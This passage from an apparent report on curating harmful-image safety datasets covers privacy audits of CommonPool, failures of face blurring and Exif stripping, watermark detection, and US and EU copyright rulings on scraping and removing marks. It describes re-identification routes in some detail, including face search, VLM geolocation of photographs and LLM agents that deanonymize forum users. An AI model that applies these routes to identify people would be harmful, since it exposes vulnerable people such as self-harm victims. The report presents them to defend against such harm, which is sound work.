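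CommonPool's curators released its 12.8 billion image links and captions in April 2023 with DataComp, a test bed for comparing ways of choosing training data. Users have since downloaded the DataComp collections more than 2.2 million times. CommonPool isn't a safety dataset, and its curators tried to filter out explicit images, but they say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, the source of UnsafeBench's real photographs. Anyone who searches such a collection for images of wounds or weapons also gets whatever personal details came with those images.

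### What the audit found

Hong and colleagues couldn't examine all 12.8 billion images, so in April 2025 they downloaded the smallest official version, a random 0.1% of the collection (12.8 million entries). About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used character-recognition software to extract text from the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft program that flags likely personal data, on that text and the captions. They checked flagged items by hand before counting them, because Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as account numbers.

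Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. In 142 entries, the text linked a full name to the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed human faces, and the curators' face detector had missed every face in 20 of them.

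To estimate how many real people's résumés are in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues ran a keyword search on a thousandth of the collection and found 3,634 images that they could still download. After discarding anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, they had 805. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news story that shared the name and at least three other details, such as a city, a job title or a graduation year. That suggests about 168,000 such résumés in the whole collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 allowing for chance, and the team uses the lower figure. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and the team dropped anyone they couldn't find online. The matching also shows how little work it takes to identify someone from a résumé once the name is visible.

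### How well the face blurring worked

CommonPool's curators ran a free face detector, SCRFD, over the images and published the position of every face it found. The download script blurs those areas by default, but users can switch the blurring off or use the same positions to find and extract the faces.

Hong and colleagues tested the detector, SCRFD, on 100,000 random images by comparing it with Rekognition, a commercial detector from Amazon. Rekognition detected faces in about 19,000 images, including 1,445 in which SCRFD had found none. The team checked those 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At a rate of 854 per 100,000, the 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with unblurred faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

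SCRFD found at least one face in about 92% of the images where Rekognition did, and most of the faces it missed occupied fewer than 400 pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square, so many would be hard to recognise from the face alone. But that count leaves out pictures in which SCRFD caught one face and missed another, as well as faces that both programs missed. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name. At that rate, CommonPool would contain around 6.7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, though 52 is a small number to scale up from.

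A safety benchmark with a few thousand harmful images doesn't have to accept this error rate, because people already look at every image to label it and can mark missed faces at the same time.

### Routes from a picture to a name

#### Face search

A face-search engine converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database of faces from the web. Clearview AI built such a database from social media photographs, and Prabhu and Birhane used commercial engines to identify women in ImageNet. Covering the face with a solid patch prevents this kind of search. Blurring is less reliable because, as Hong and colleagues note, software can sometimes reverse it. Removing captions or location data does not affect a face search.

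#### Reverse image search

A reverse image search finds web pages that contain copies of a picture. Blurring a face does little to prevent re-identification, because the rest of the picture still matches and the search may find a copy that shows the face.

*Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) mainly tests whether software can match a person in an altered video with the same person at a different moment in the original. Matching frames from the same moment is easier, because the pose, viewpoint and background agree. An attacker with an altered copy of a scraped photograph often has this easier task, since the original is still online. If the dataset includes the link, the attacker doesn't have to search for the original.

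People can also find pictures by searching with text. LAION's CLIP retrieval tool let people type a description and see matching images from LAION-5B. LAION presented it as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that it also helps anyone gathering information about somebody else. The website has closed, but the code still runs on a private computer.

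A locked server, as in the proposed data trust, protects best against image search. Gated access is weaker because an approved user can still upload a picture to a search engine, though the access terms can forbid this.

#### Captions and file names

Hong and colleagues found captions that named people whose faces the script had blurred. An image's web address can also reveal a name if the uploader put it in the file name. Altering the image leaves these names in place, so removing them requires deleting the text and renaming the files. An automatic name finder is not enough, because it can miss a nickname or the name of a small school. A model that only labels images doesn't need the original caption, so the whole caption can be deleted with little loss. CommonPool's table, however, keeps the caption and address even after the host has removed the picture.

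#### Location data in the file

Cameras and phones can write the time, the owner's name and the coordinates into an image file, in fields called Exif tags. Many people don't know that they upload these tags with the picture. In the sample of 12.8 million, about 102,000 images had a location tag. The auditors re-read 5,000 of the tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of those images also carried a full name. If the same rates hold throughout CommonPool, around 29 million of its images contain exact coordinates.

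This route to re-identification is the easiest to close. Any researcher can strip the tags in seconds, and doing so doesn't affect an image classifier, which uses only the pixels. However, stripping them from a copy doesn't help if the dataset also links to the original file, and it doesn't hide a place that someone can recognise in the picture.

#### Tattoos, clothing and build

Replacing a face leaves clothing and tattoos visible, and *ReGenHuman* (2026) notes that current software can use them to match a person across pictures even when the face is perfectly hidden. *MIRAGE* (2026), which deals with bystanders filmed by smart glasses, adds that body shape, silhouette and movement can also identify people. Replacing the whole body with a generated one can prevent this, provided the generator doesn't work from the original person's appearance. *ReGenHuman* criticises an earlier full-body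 method, FADM, for relying on that appearance.

A stranger needs another picture of the same person for comparison, ideally in the same clothes. A relative or colleague doesn't need one.

#### The background

General-purpose VLMs can now guess where many photographs were taken. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 4,536 Flickr photographs and measured how far each guess was from the true location.

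| Model | Within 100 m | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 7.5% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 5.7% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 40.3% |

The models could have seen these photographs and their coordinates in training. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by counting guesses within 10 metres of the true location, because a model that had memorised the coordinates should often be that accurate. Only about 0.5% of guesses were that close, so the models seem to have worked out most locations from the pictures themselves.

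The researchers used one short prompt. A determined attacker can do more, such as using an agent that calls tools and reasons in several steps, as in *GEO-Detective* (2025). But Flickr photographs include many streets and landmarks, and Jiang and colleagues give no separate results for private rooms. The rates are probably much lower for bedrooms and bathrooms, where people take many self-harm and intimate pictures.

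*VeilLens* (2026) treats any location guess within 10 km as a privacy failure, but how close a guess must be to do harm depends on the place. An area that size holds millions of people in central Tokyo but may hold only a few hundred in a rural district, where a first name could be enough to identify the person.

Cropping out or replacing the background blocks this route, but blurring the face and stripping Exif tags do not. Companies can also train their models to limit the location details they give, but this is unreliable. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested whether four small open models adjusted the detail of their answers to the scene, for example by naming a landmark but not the address of a private home. Between 23% and 44% of the answers gave more detail than human annotators had judged appropriate.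 Adjusting the model's internal state as it wrote reduced this from 43.6% to 30.7% for one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out such a safeguard, so dataset makers shouldn't rely on it.

#### Other posts

An anonymous picture is easier to locate when an attacker also has the person's other pictures. Jiang and colleagues found this while looking for flaws in geolocation benchmarks. GeoRanker, a specialised system that looks up similar photographs in a database, placed 25.1% of the Flickr pictures within 1 km. When the researchers removed all other photographs by the same accounts from the database, the share fell to 12.1%. They treat the difference as a flaw in the benchmark, because the system was partly recognising the photographer instead of the place. The same effect is a danger to someone who posts a self-harm picture under a false name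 and holiday pictures under a real one.

Text can be linked to people in a similar way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised the users' posts, leaving out names, user names and personal links. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had never tried to hide. The experiment used no images, but it shows that removing obvious identifiers from someone's posts may not be enough to keep them anonymous.

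For *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 social media users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, and planted clues in the text and pictures to private facts such as a home address or workplace. About 63% of the exposed facts required clues from more than one post. The researchers designed the data this way, following patterns they saw in real accounts, so the figure doesn't measure how common such leaks are. Their agent Argus, which keeps a list of hypotheses and checks them against later posts, scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for precise and sensitive facts. The best existing method scored 0.44, and Argus's lead was largest on facts that depended on several posts.

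No change to a single picture fully prevents this kind of re-identification, because much of the evidence lies outside the dataset. Researchers can make it harder by deleting user names and dates, and by not releasing several pictures from the same account.

### A self-harm photograph with the face blurred

Suppose a nineteen-year-old posts a photograph on a peer-support forum. It shows their face, a forearm with fresh cuts, and a bedroom with a window and a football scarf on the wall. The caption gives a first name and mentions exams at a particular college. A researcher collecting images of self-harm blurs the face and releases the picture with its link and caption.

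The blur gives almost no protection, because anyone who follows the link can see the face for as long as the forum keeps the post. If the forum deletes it, the caption still gives a first name and a college, the scarf suggests a town, and the view from the window may narrow the search further. A stranger would have to combine these clues, but a classmate would need only the caption, and a sibling would recognise the room. Tests of automated matching don't measure recognition by people who know the person, although being identified within a family or college may do the most harm.

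The researcher can easily remove most of the risk by dropping the caption, keeping the link in a private file in case of a removal request, and cropping the picture to the forearm. The scars and any tattoo near them would still be visible and could identify the person.

#### Why the harm is greater than with an ordinary picture

Identifying someone does more harm when the photograph shows self-harm than when it shows a picnic, because it reveals a mental health crisis to employers, landlords and anyone with a grudge. The dataset's label adds to the harm by making the image searchable as self-harm, even after the person has been well for ten years. The label can also be wrong, and a person whose accidental injury is labelled "self-harm" has no practical way to correct every copy. For people in pictures of violence, the location may matter more than the label, since the attacker may still be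 looking for them. Someone in a stolen intimate image may get threats or demands for more pictures.

Identification and sensitivity therefore have to be considered together. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to do this by sorting the details in a picture into four levels.

| Level | Kind of detail | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies someone by itself | Recognisable face |
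| 2 | Sensitive, or points to a person with a little more information | Self-harm |
| 3 | Harmless alone, but helps to identify someone in combination | Age, scarf, college |
| 4 | Usually harmless | Bedroom furniture |

They then calculate a score from 0 to 1. A picture with any level 1 detail scores at least 0.711, and a picture whose most serious detail is at level 2 scores between 0.514 and 0.711. Blurring the face would move the self-harm photograph from the top range to the one below.

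The levels are a useful checklist, but the score is a poor guide to harm because it mainly reflects how easily a picture identifies someone. By design, one detail from a higher level outweighs any number from lower levels. A full name is at level 2, below a recognisable face. A cheerful portrait that shows the person's face therefore scores higher than a faceless self-harm photograph that includes their full name, although most people would surely prefer to be in the portrait.

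Tsaprazlis and colleagues also found that leading VLMs underestimate privacy risks that arise from combinations of details. A researcher who uses a VLM to screen a dataset may therefore find the passports but miss details, such as the scarf, that can identify someone when combined with others.

#### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person can be harmed even though nobody involved seems to have done anything wrong. The paper calls this compositional privacy harm and sets three conditions: each step is lawful on its own, every step is necessary for the harm, and the result breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information and has a real effect on them. In its example, a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the illness to insurers tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot later helps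 with an insurance form and mentions regular hospital visits. The insurer's software then rates the person as a higher risk.

The self-harm photograph could follow a similar path from the forum to a dataset, to a company that builds a screening tool, and then to an employer. The third condition clearly holds, since people post on a support forum to get support. The first condition probably holds in the United States but may fail in Europe, where the picture is health data.

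The second condition is not always met, because the employer could sometimes have found the forum post without the dataset. But a dataset can preserve a picture that the forum has deleted, and it puts the picture under a heading that makes it easy to find. In those cases the researcher's copy is a necessary step. An ethics board that checks only whether the collection was lawful will miss this, so it should also ask who could use the released files and what other information they could combine with them.

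### What anonymisation costs a model

Blurring faces reduces a model's accuracy only slightly when its task isn't to recognise faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) took models trained on unaltered pictures and tested them on versions with the faces blurred or covered by coloured patches. Their top-5 accuracy, how often the right answer is among a model's five best guesses, fell by between 0.7% and 1.5% on average. Blurring reduced accuracy the least, perhaps because it leaves some information behind, which is also why it protects people less. Part of the drop came from the mismatch between unaltered training pictures and altered test pictures, so training on blurred images might reduce it.

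CommonPool's curators trained models on images with blurred faces, and these performed about as well on their benchmarks as models trained on unblurred images. The models could still predict race and gender much better than chance. The curators thought the models might be using other cues or faces the detector had missed.

Removing more of the person reduces accuracy further. *ReGenHuman* reports that software gets much worse at recognising actions and answering questions about a video once faces, skin and clothing are covered. A self-harm detector needs visible skin. None of these results measure wound detection, but it's hard to see how a model could find cuts on a painted-over arm.

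How much a researcher can hide thus depends on the category:

- For self-harm on an arm or leg, the face can go, and often the room as well. Too close a crop may remove the context that separates self-harm from surgery or stage make-up.
- For hate symbols, a flag or poster can stay while everyone around it disappears. A tattoo can't, since it is both the symbol to be detected and a way to recognise the person.
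- For violence, a model may need the posture of two people and the distance between them. Replacing both people with generated ones could preserve this, but might also change who seems to be hitting whom.
- For facial injuries, signs of fear or pain, and judging whether someone is a minor, the face is the evidence. A generated face may keep the expression but lose the bruise or change the apparent age.

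Going by the UnsafeBench results, replacing real wounds or faces with generated ones may also make a classifier worse at recognising real ones. If a team blurs faces only in the harmful pictures, the classifier may learn to treat a blurred face as a sign of harm, and score well in testing without learning to recognise a wound. The team should apply the same blurring to safe and unsafe pictures.

A team that already holds original images on a secure server can measure how much accuracy it would lose by altering them. It can make an altered copy of each image, run the same classifiers on both sets, and compare the results for each category. If hiding faces and rooms makes no real difference for self-harm, there is no scientific reason to release images that show them. If hiding faces makes the classifiers much less accurate on facial injuries, the team has a specific reason to keep those originals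 on the secure server.

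## Copyright notices and watermarks in CommonPool

Some of the details that can expose people in CommonPool's pictures also show who made a picture and on what terms it can be used. A photographer's name in a file tag or across the corner of an image may be the only credit the photographer gets. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched CommonPool for such marks to learn how creators and websites state their wishes and whether the people who collect images heed them. (This Lee is not the lead author of the MemeSafetyBench paper.)

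### Notices, terms of service and robots.txt

Lee and colleagues looked for copyright notices in the caption, any software-readable text in the image, and the Exif copyright field. They searched only images with English captions. The table gives the results for the larger of their two samples, which had 47.7 million images that users could still download.

| Where the notice was | Images | Share of sample |
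|---|---|---|
| Exif copyright field | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Writing in the image | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| At least one of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

The sample comes from 1% of CommonPool, so the full collection should contain about 122 million English-captioned images with a notice. Few images had a notice in more than one place. A curator who checked only the captions would have found about 8% of the images with a notice.

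The 122 million figure is best read as the number of images whose users would find it hard to claim they didn't know somebody had rights in them. A photograph is under copyright whether or not it has a notice, so the lack of one doesn't make the other 97% of the images free to use. Some of the notices do permit reuse, since the search terms included the six Creative Commons licences.

Nearly 90% of the images with copyright notices had them in the Exif tags, which can also contain the coordinates of a home. Deleting every tag to protect the people depicted also deletes the photographer's name. Researchers can avoid this by deleting the location fields and moving the copyright field to a separate file.

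The team also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45% of the images in their smaller sample. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. Most of these terms don't mention AI, and sites that forbid both scraping and AI use supplied 3.2% of the images. A third of the images came from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes, a condition that many university safety projects would meet.

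These terms are an imperfect guide to what creators want, because they come from whoever stores the file. CommonPool lists the address of each image but not of the page where it appeared. More than a quarter of the images from the top domains sat on content delivery networks, which store files for other companies' websites. If a newspaper keeps its photographs on Amazon's storage service, Amazon's terms don't show what the newspaper would allow. Lee and colleagues want curators to publish the page address too. For harmful images, it would be safer to keep that address in a private file, like the image link.

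Many sites had used robots.txt to block AI companies specifically. In the smaller sample, about 578,000 images came from hosts whose robots.txt files named OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and 93% of those images were on hosts that blocked it completely. Far fewer hosts blocked all crawlers. A CommonPool download doesn't normally use a blocked crawler's name, so it goes through.

Some refusals also came too late to have any effect. Common Crawl, whose archive supplied CommonPool's links, obeys robots.txt, yet Lee and colleagues found about 314,000 images on sites that fully blocked its crawler. The sites probably added the rule after Common Crawl's visit, but new users still follow the published links to them. A safety team can check each host's current robots.txt before downloading and treat a ban on any AI crawler as a refusal.

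### How well software finds watermarks

Watermarks were more common than written notices. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random CommonPool images and found a watermark on 106, or 11.1%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 9% and 13%, which would mean more than a billion watermarked images in the whole collection.

CommonPool has too many images to check by hand, so the team tested four automatic watermark detectors. Two were image models trained to spot watermarks, and two were vision-language models that were given a definition of a watermark and asked whether each image had one. The best detector on a standard test set, a version of YoloV8, had an F1 score of 96.7%. On the CommonPool images it scored 46.8%, and none of the four scored above 55%.

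On CommonPool, YoloV8 found 51.9% of the watermarked images (its recall), and 42.6% of the images it flagged had a watermark (its precision). At those rates, in a set of 1,000 images with 111 watermarked, it would find about 58 of the watermarked images and miss 53. It would flag about 136 images in total, 78 of them wrongly. A team that deleted every flagged image would lose those 78 images without watermarks, and about 6% of the remaining 864 would still have a watermark.

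The next table shows the same calculation for the other detectors. The last row uses the watermark scores that LAION-5B's curators published with their dataset. Lee and colleagues checked those scores against 1,308 random LAION-5B images, of which 13.5% had a mark.

| Detector, per 1,000 images | Marked images found | Marked images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloV8 | 58 | 53 | 78 |
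| MobileViTv2 | 83 | 28 | 668 |
| RolmOCR (VLM) | 66 | 45 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B (VLM) | 82 | 29 | 117 |
| LAION-5B's published scores | 69 | 66 | 133 |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. YoloV8 classified 86.9% of the CommonPool images correctly, but a program that labeled every image unmarked would have been correct for 88.9%.

The trained detectors did badly mainly because they mistook other text in images for watermarks. This matters more for a safety dataset than for most others, because its images contain a lot of text in memes, hate slogans and protest placards. A team that used a detector to choose which images to exclude would probably lose a large part of its hate category and still keep many photographers' watermarked work.

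UnsafeBench's 5,060 labelled real images come from LAION-5B. If they had watermarks at the rate Lee and colleagues found when they checked random LAION-5B images by hand, about 680 would have them. The actual number could be quite different, because Qu and colleagues searched for harmful images. A set this small doesn't need a watermark detector, because annotators could transcribe any watermarks while labelling.

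### Keeping the mark

A researcher can keep a picture with a copyright notice or watermark as it is, exclude it, or remove the mark. Keeping the mark is simplest and preserves the credit, but a model trained on the pictures may learn to rely on the mark.

Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on ImageNet associated Chinese watermarks with the class "carton", presumably because many of the carton photographs had such marks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested how widespread the problem was. They added a random string of seven characters to copies of 998 ImageNet pictures, making separate versions with Chinese characters, Latin characters, Hindi characters and digits. They then measured how well each class output of 20 widely used models separated the marked copies from the originals.

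Latin letters and digits mostly triggered classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", which tend to have writing on them. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and they triggered classes unrelated to writing, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In the GoogLeNet model, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Bykov and colleagues also cite an earlier result that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures cut models' performance by 10.6% on average.

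A violence classifier could go wrong in the same way. If most of its violent training pictures come from one news agency and its safe ones come from elsewhere, it may learn to recognise the agency's logo instead of violence. It would then flag the agency's football photographs and miss a stabbing filmed on a phone. Testing would not reveal the problem if the test pictures came from the same sources.

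The team can prevent this without altering the marks by including harmless pictures from the same agency, so that the logo no longer predicts the label. To test for the problem, it can add an invented mark to some of its unmarked pictures, as Bykov and colleagues did, and see whether the classifier's output changes. It may also be possible to repair a model that already has the problem. Bykov and colleagues retrained the last layer of one model for a new task, leaving out the internal features most sensitive to Chinese marks. Leaving out 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the reliance on watermarks, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

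The objection hardly applies to a benchmark, because models shouldn't be trained on it. Marks are probably an advantage in a benchmark, since users send marked pictures and screenshots to AI systems. But a model that learned from other data to rely on a logo could still score too well on a benchmark full of that logo, so the benchmark's makers should report results for marked and unmarked pictures separately.

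### Excluding marked images

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) excluded likely stock or agency photos and watermarked images from their dataset, which is meant for training image generators, not for safety work. They selected its 103.8 million images from 2.9 billion image-text pairs, most of them from LAION and a similar collection called COYO. They removed 2.42 million images whose web addresses contained the name of a stock-photo site or picture agency, then another 3.36 million that looked watermarked. Their own detector flagged 2.70 million of these, and LAION's flagged about 0.66 million more. Removing every image that either detector flagged loses some clean images but catches more watermarked ones.

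The list of sites identifies images that no watermark detector could. Aubin and colleagues found that most of the images from Unsplash and Pexels, and some from Getty, had no visible watermark.

It's hard to tell how many marked pictures are still in MONET. The 3.36 million were only about 3% of the images left at that stage, while Lee and colleagues counted 13.5% by hand in LAION-5B. Earlier steps, including a filter that kept attractive pictures, must have removed some of the others. Aubin and colleagues report seeing no watermarks among pictures with low detector scores, but they give no error rates. Checking 1,000 random MONET images by hand would take an afternoon and would be enough to estimate how many marked pictures remain.

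MONET's method for removing duplicates can also undermine its exclusion of watermarked pictures. Before the watermark check, a program grouped near-identical pictures, including copies that differed only by a watermark or logo, and kept the one with the best combination of resolution and visual appeal. The check removes the picture if the program kept the photographer's marked original, but if it kept a copy with the mark cropped out, the picture stays in the dataset without credit. Checking every copy for marks before choosing one, and excluding the whole group if any copy has a mark, would prevent this.

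Aubin and colleagues write that their filters "are not a representation of legal clearance". They are right, since an unmarked photograph can still belong to someone.

News photographs of violence often have an agency's mark, so excluding marked pictures from a safety dataset would also shift its violence category towards amateur footage and uncredited reposts, whose origins are hardest to trace. But excluding them does protect both the creator and the person depicted, which neither of the other treatments can do.

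### Stripping the mark

A watermark has several uses, and stripping it from a picture ends all of them, though the team keeps the picture and the model has no logo to learn.

Removing a mark most obviously removes the creator's credit, but it may also remove the only way to trace the picture to its source. Without the photographer's name, the researcher who found the forum copy of the protester's picture could not easily find the newspaper's caption or ask about the circumstances. If a picture is staged or commercial, the agency that marked it may know whether the person in it signed a release. Removing the mark can therefore hurt the person depicted as well as the creator.

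Many watermarks also show that the owner does not allow free use. Picture agencies, for example, put large watermarks across their preview images so that nobody will use the images without paying. Once the watermark is removed, a later user sees a clean photograph in a research dataset and may reasonably assume that someone obtained permission.

Removing a watermark also damages the picture. Cropping can cut out the context that distinguishes an assault from a rugby tackle. Painting over the mark or reconstructing what lies beneath it means inventing part of the image. If the mark crosses a wound, the software has to estimate where the cut ends, and the label then describes a partly invented injury. A benchmark of pictures with their marks removed also no longer resembles what users send, even though the real pictures were collected for their realism.

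Some marks should still be hidden from other users. The mark on an intimate picture is sometimes the account name of the person in it, so leaving it visible would identify her. The team should cover the mark with a plain patch, which adds no made-up image content, and keep the name in a locked file in case she asks for removal. As with blurred faces, the team should also put the same patch on some pictures with other labels.

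### Copyright exceptions for research

Whether researchers may copy a marked picture depends on where they work. The United States has no specific exception for AI research, so researchers there rely on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether copying is fair by weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

Recent court rulings on AI have reached different outcomes. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California held that Meta's copying of authors' books to train its language models was fair use on the evidence presented. In 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup that had used material from its rival Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this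 was not a generative AI case.

An image safety classifier isn't generative either, so a photographer might try to use the Third Circuit's ruling against its makers. But the comparison is weak, because the startup was building a competitor to Westlaw, and a violence filter isn't a substitute for a news photograph. A better argument would be that the photographer lost income from licences for AI training. Publishing the image files would be harder to defend than training on them privately, because anyone could then take the photograph from the dataset without paying.

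The European Union has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. One covers scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and creators can't opt out of it. The other also covers companies, but creators can opt out. According to The Decoder, the German version of this second exception requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable, and users must delete their copies once they no longer need them for the analysis.

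The leading case involves a watermarked photograph in a dataset that safety researchers have used. LAION had downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its description. The picture had a watermark, according to heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer*, and LAION stated that it had deleted its copy after the analysis. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the agency's terms barred automated programs from scraping or downloading.

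Kneschke lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court held that LAION, as a non-commercial research association, could rely on the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. Westphal and Preiss (2025) report in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* that the court also held the opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable. An opt-out written in ordinary language was therefore insufficient even under the exception that allows opt-outs.

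This may not be final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date.

If the ruling stands, a German university team can probably copy a photograph of a wound for research even when the photographer has plainly refused. A company such as Apple would presumably have to rely on the general exception and obey machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt. A lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) expected this loss of control to trouble many photographers. Their concern is reasonable, because most of them will never learn which category of user has their work.

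LAION published links, so its court victory doesn't establish that a team may distribute image files. The exception also covers only copyright, so a researcher may be allowed to use a photo despite the photographer's objection but still lack a GDPR exception for the health data of the wounded person it shows.

In a case the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI, a New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt does not breach the US ban on circumventing technical protections (Sookman, 2025). Scraping a site against its owner's wishes may still break other laws or the site's terms.

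### Liability for removing a mark in the United States

Under American law, removing a mark from a picture is a separate wrong from copying the picture. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, its author's name and its terms of use. Bersh (2026) writes in *Beyond Infringement* that the original aim was to inform internet users of the terms attached to a work. A watermark with a photographer's or agency's name very likely counts as copyright management information.

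The section prohibits intentionally removing this information or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person knows or has reason to know that it will help or hide an infringement. Several rulings from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to how these conditions apply to datasets.

The case closest to image research concerns 3D models. Austin Beaulier, an artist, had published models under Creative Commons licences with a "NoAI" tag on their web pages. He alleged that Meta found them through an academic dataset and converted them into training material, losing the tag and the credit. As Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains, the court accepted that the tag was copyright management information and that it had been removed. It dismissed the claim because Meta had converted every file in the same way to make it usable,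 so the loss was an unintentional side effect. The court also found that training inside the company was not "distribution". Beaulier may file an amended complaint.

On this reasoning, a research team whose resizing script drops the Exif tags is probably safe. A team that runs a watermark remover is less safe, because the program's purpose is to remove the mark. If the team then puts the stripped pictures online, it can't claim to have used them only internally.

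Such a team could still argue that its copying was fair use. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria held that removing copyright information in the course of a fair use can't violate section 1202, because there is no infringement for the removal to help or hide. A New Jersey court had taken the opposite view in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* in 2015. Chhabria's view seems more sensible for a laboratory that keeps its pictures private. It helps less with a public release, because the laboratory has reason to expect that some people who download the clean copies may use them in ways that aren't fair use.

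The appeals courts haven't settled whether stripping copyright information from training data breaks the law. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers complained that an AI coding tool reproduced their code without the licence notices. The court held that the tool doesn't remove anything, because it creates new works that never had the notices. It refused to consider the programmers' separate argument about the training data because they had forfeited it. That argument is the one that matters for a dataset of photographs, since a stripped photograph is still a copy of the original.

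On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived a lawsuit about training data. The news publisher Raw Story accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing titles, authors' names and similar details from thousands of articles. According to Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, the court found that the publisher had plausibly shown a right to sue and should be allowed to amend its complaint. *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) also reports the revival. The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Until a court rules on the merits, a laboratory that wants to avoid the risk can keep copyright notices and watermarks on the images it uses, or exclude images that carry them.

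### Credit for the makers of abusive images

A creator with a good claim to credit may have no legal right to it. The digital rights group EFF (2025) argues that Congress did not create a general right to attribution when it passed section 1202. Crediting photographers in research datasets is therefore largely an ethical question, and whether to credit the creator of a harmful image depends on what the creator did.

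If a man hides a camera in a changing room, sells the pictures, and stamps each with the name of his website, he may well hold the copyright, but researchers owe him no credit. People normally credit a photographer to recognise the work and to help the photographer find more of it. Here both would reward the abuse, and printing the website's name would lead readers to more pictures of his victims. Paying him for a licence would be worse, because it would fund him. A team shouldn't want his pictures unless it has a reason that the victims would probably accept.

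The abuser's name on the pictures is still valuable as evidence. It can help the police find him and help victims find other copies to remove. The team should therefore keep the name in a restricted record and report it where appropriate, but not credit him or include his name in anything that other users see.

Whether a creator deserves credit depends on whether they took part in the abuse or arranged it, and much less on whether they made money. The photographer at the march earned a fee from a picture of a bleeding protester, but didn't cause the injury, and the picture may help hold the police officer to account. That photographer deserves credit, as long as giving it doesn't endanger the protester. A soldier who humiliates a prisoner and photographs the result deserves none, even if the picture never earned anything.

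A studio that threatened a performer may have an ordinary-looking logo and complete paperwork, so researchers often won't know about the threat, and even a careful team could credit the studio in good faith. If the team learns of the threat later, it should withdraw both the credit and the pictures. A logo may also belong to a website that merely reposted someone else's photograph, so it doesn't always identify the creator.

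Sometimes the victim in a picture is also its creator. If a woman photographs herself for a partner who then posts the picture, she has the strongest claim to it, but publishing her name would add to the harm. The team should treat her authorship as a reason to remove the picture if she asks, and should publish her name only if she wants it to.

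## What a provenance record for a harmful image should contain

A research team needs a record of each picture to credit the photographer, answer a removal request or prove that it screened for abuse images. Most standard schemes for documenting data describe a dataset as a whole, which doesn't help a protester photographed with a head wound who needs to know about one picture among thousands.

### What the main schemes record

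The best-known scheme is the datasheet, the questionnaire that Apple's team filled in for VLSU. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018. It covers why a dataset was built, what it contains, how it was collected and who maintains it. It also covers whether people in the data can be identified, whether they consented and how they can withdraw consent. The questions are good, but nobody has to answer them well, as Apple's "N/A" entries show. Even an honest answer usually covers the images as a group. An answer such as "We collected the images from the web" doesn't help anyone find out where a particular picture came from.

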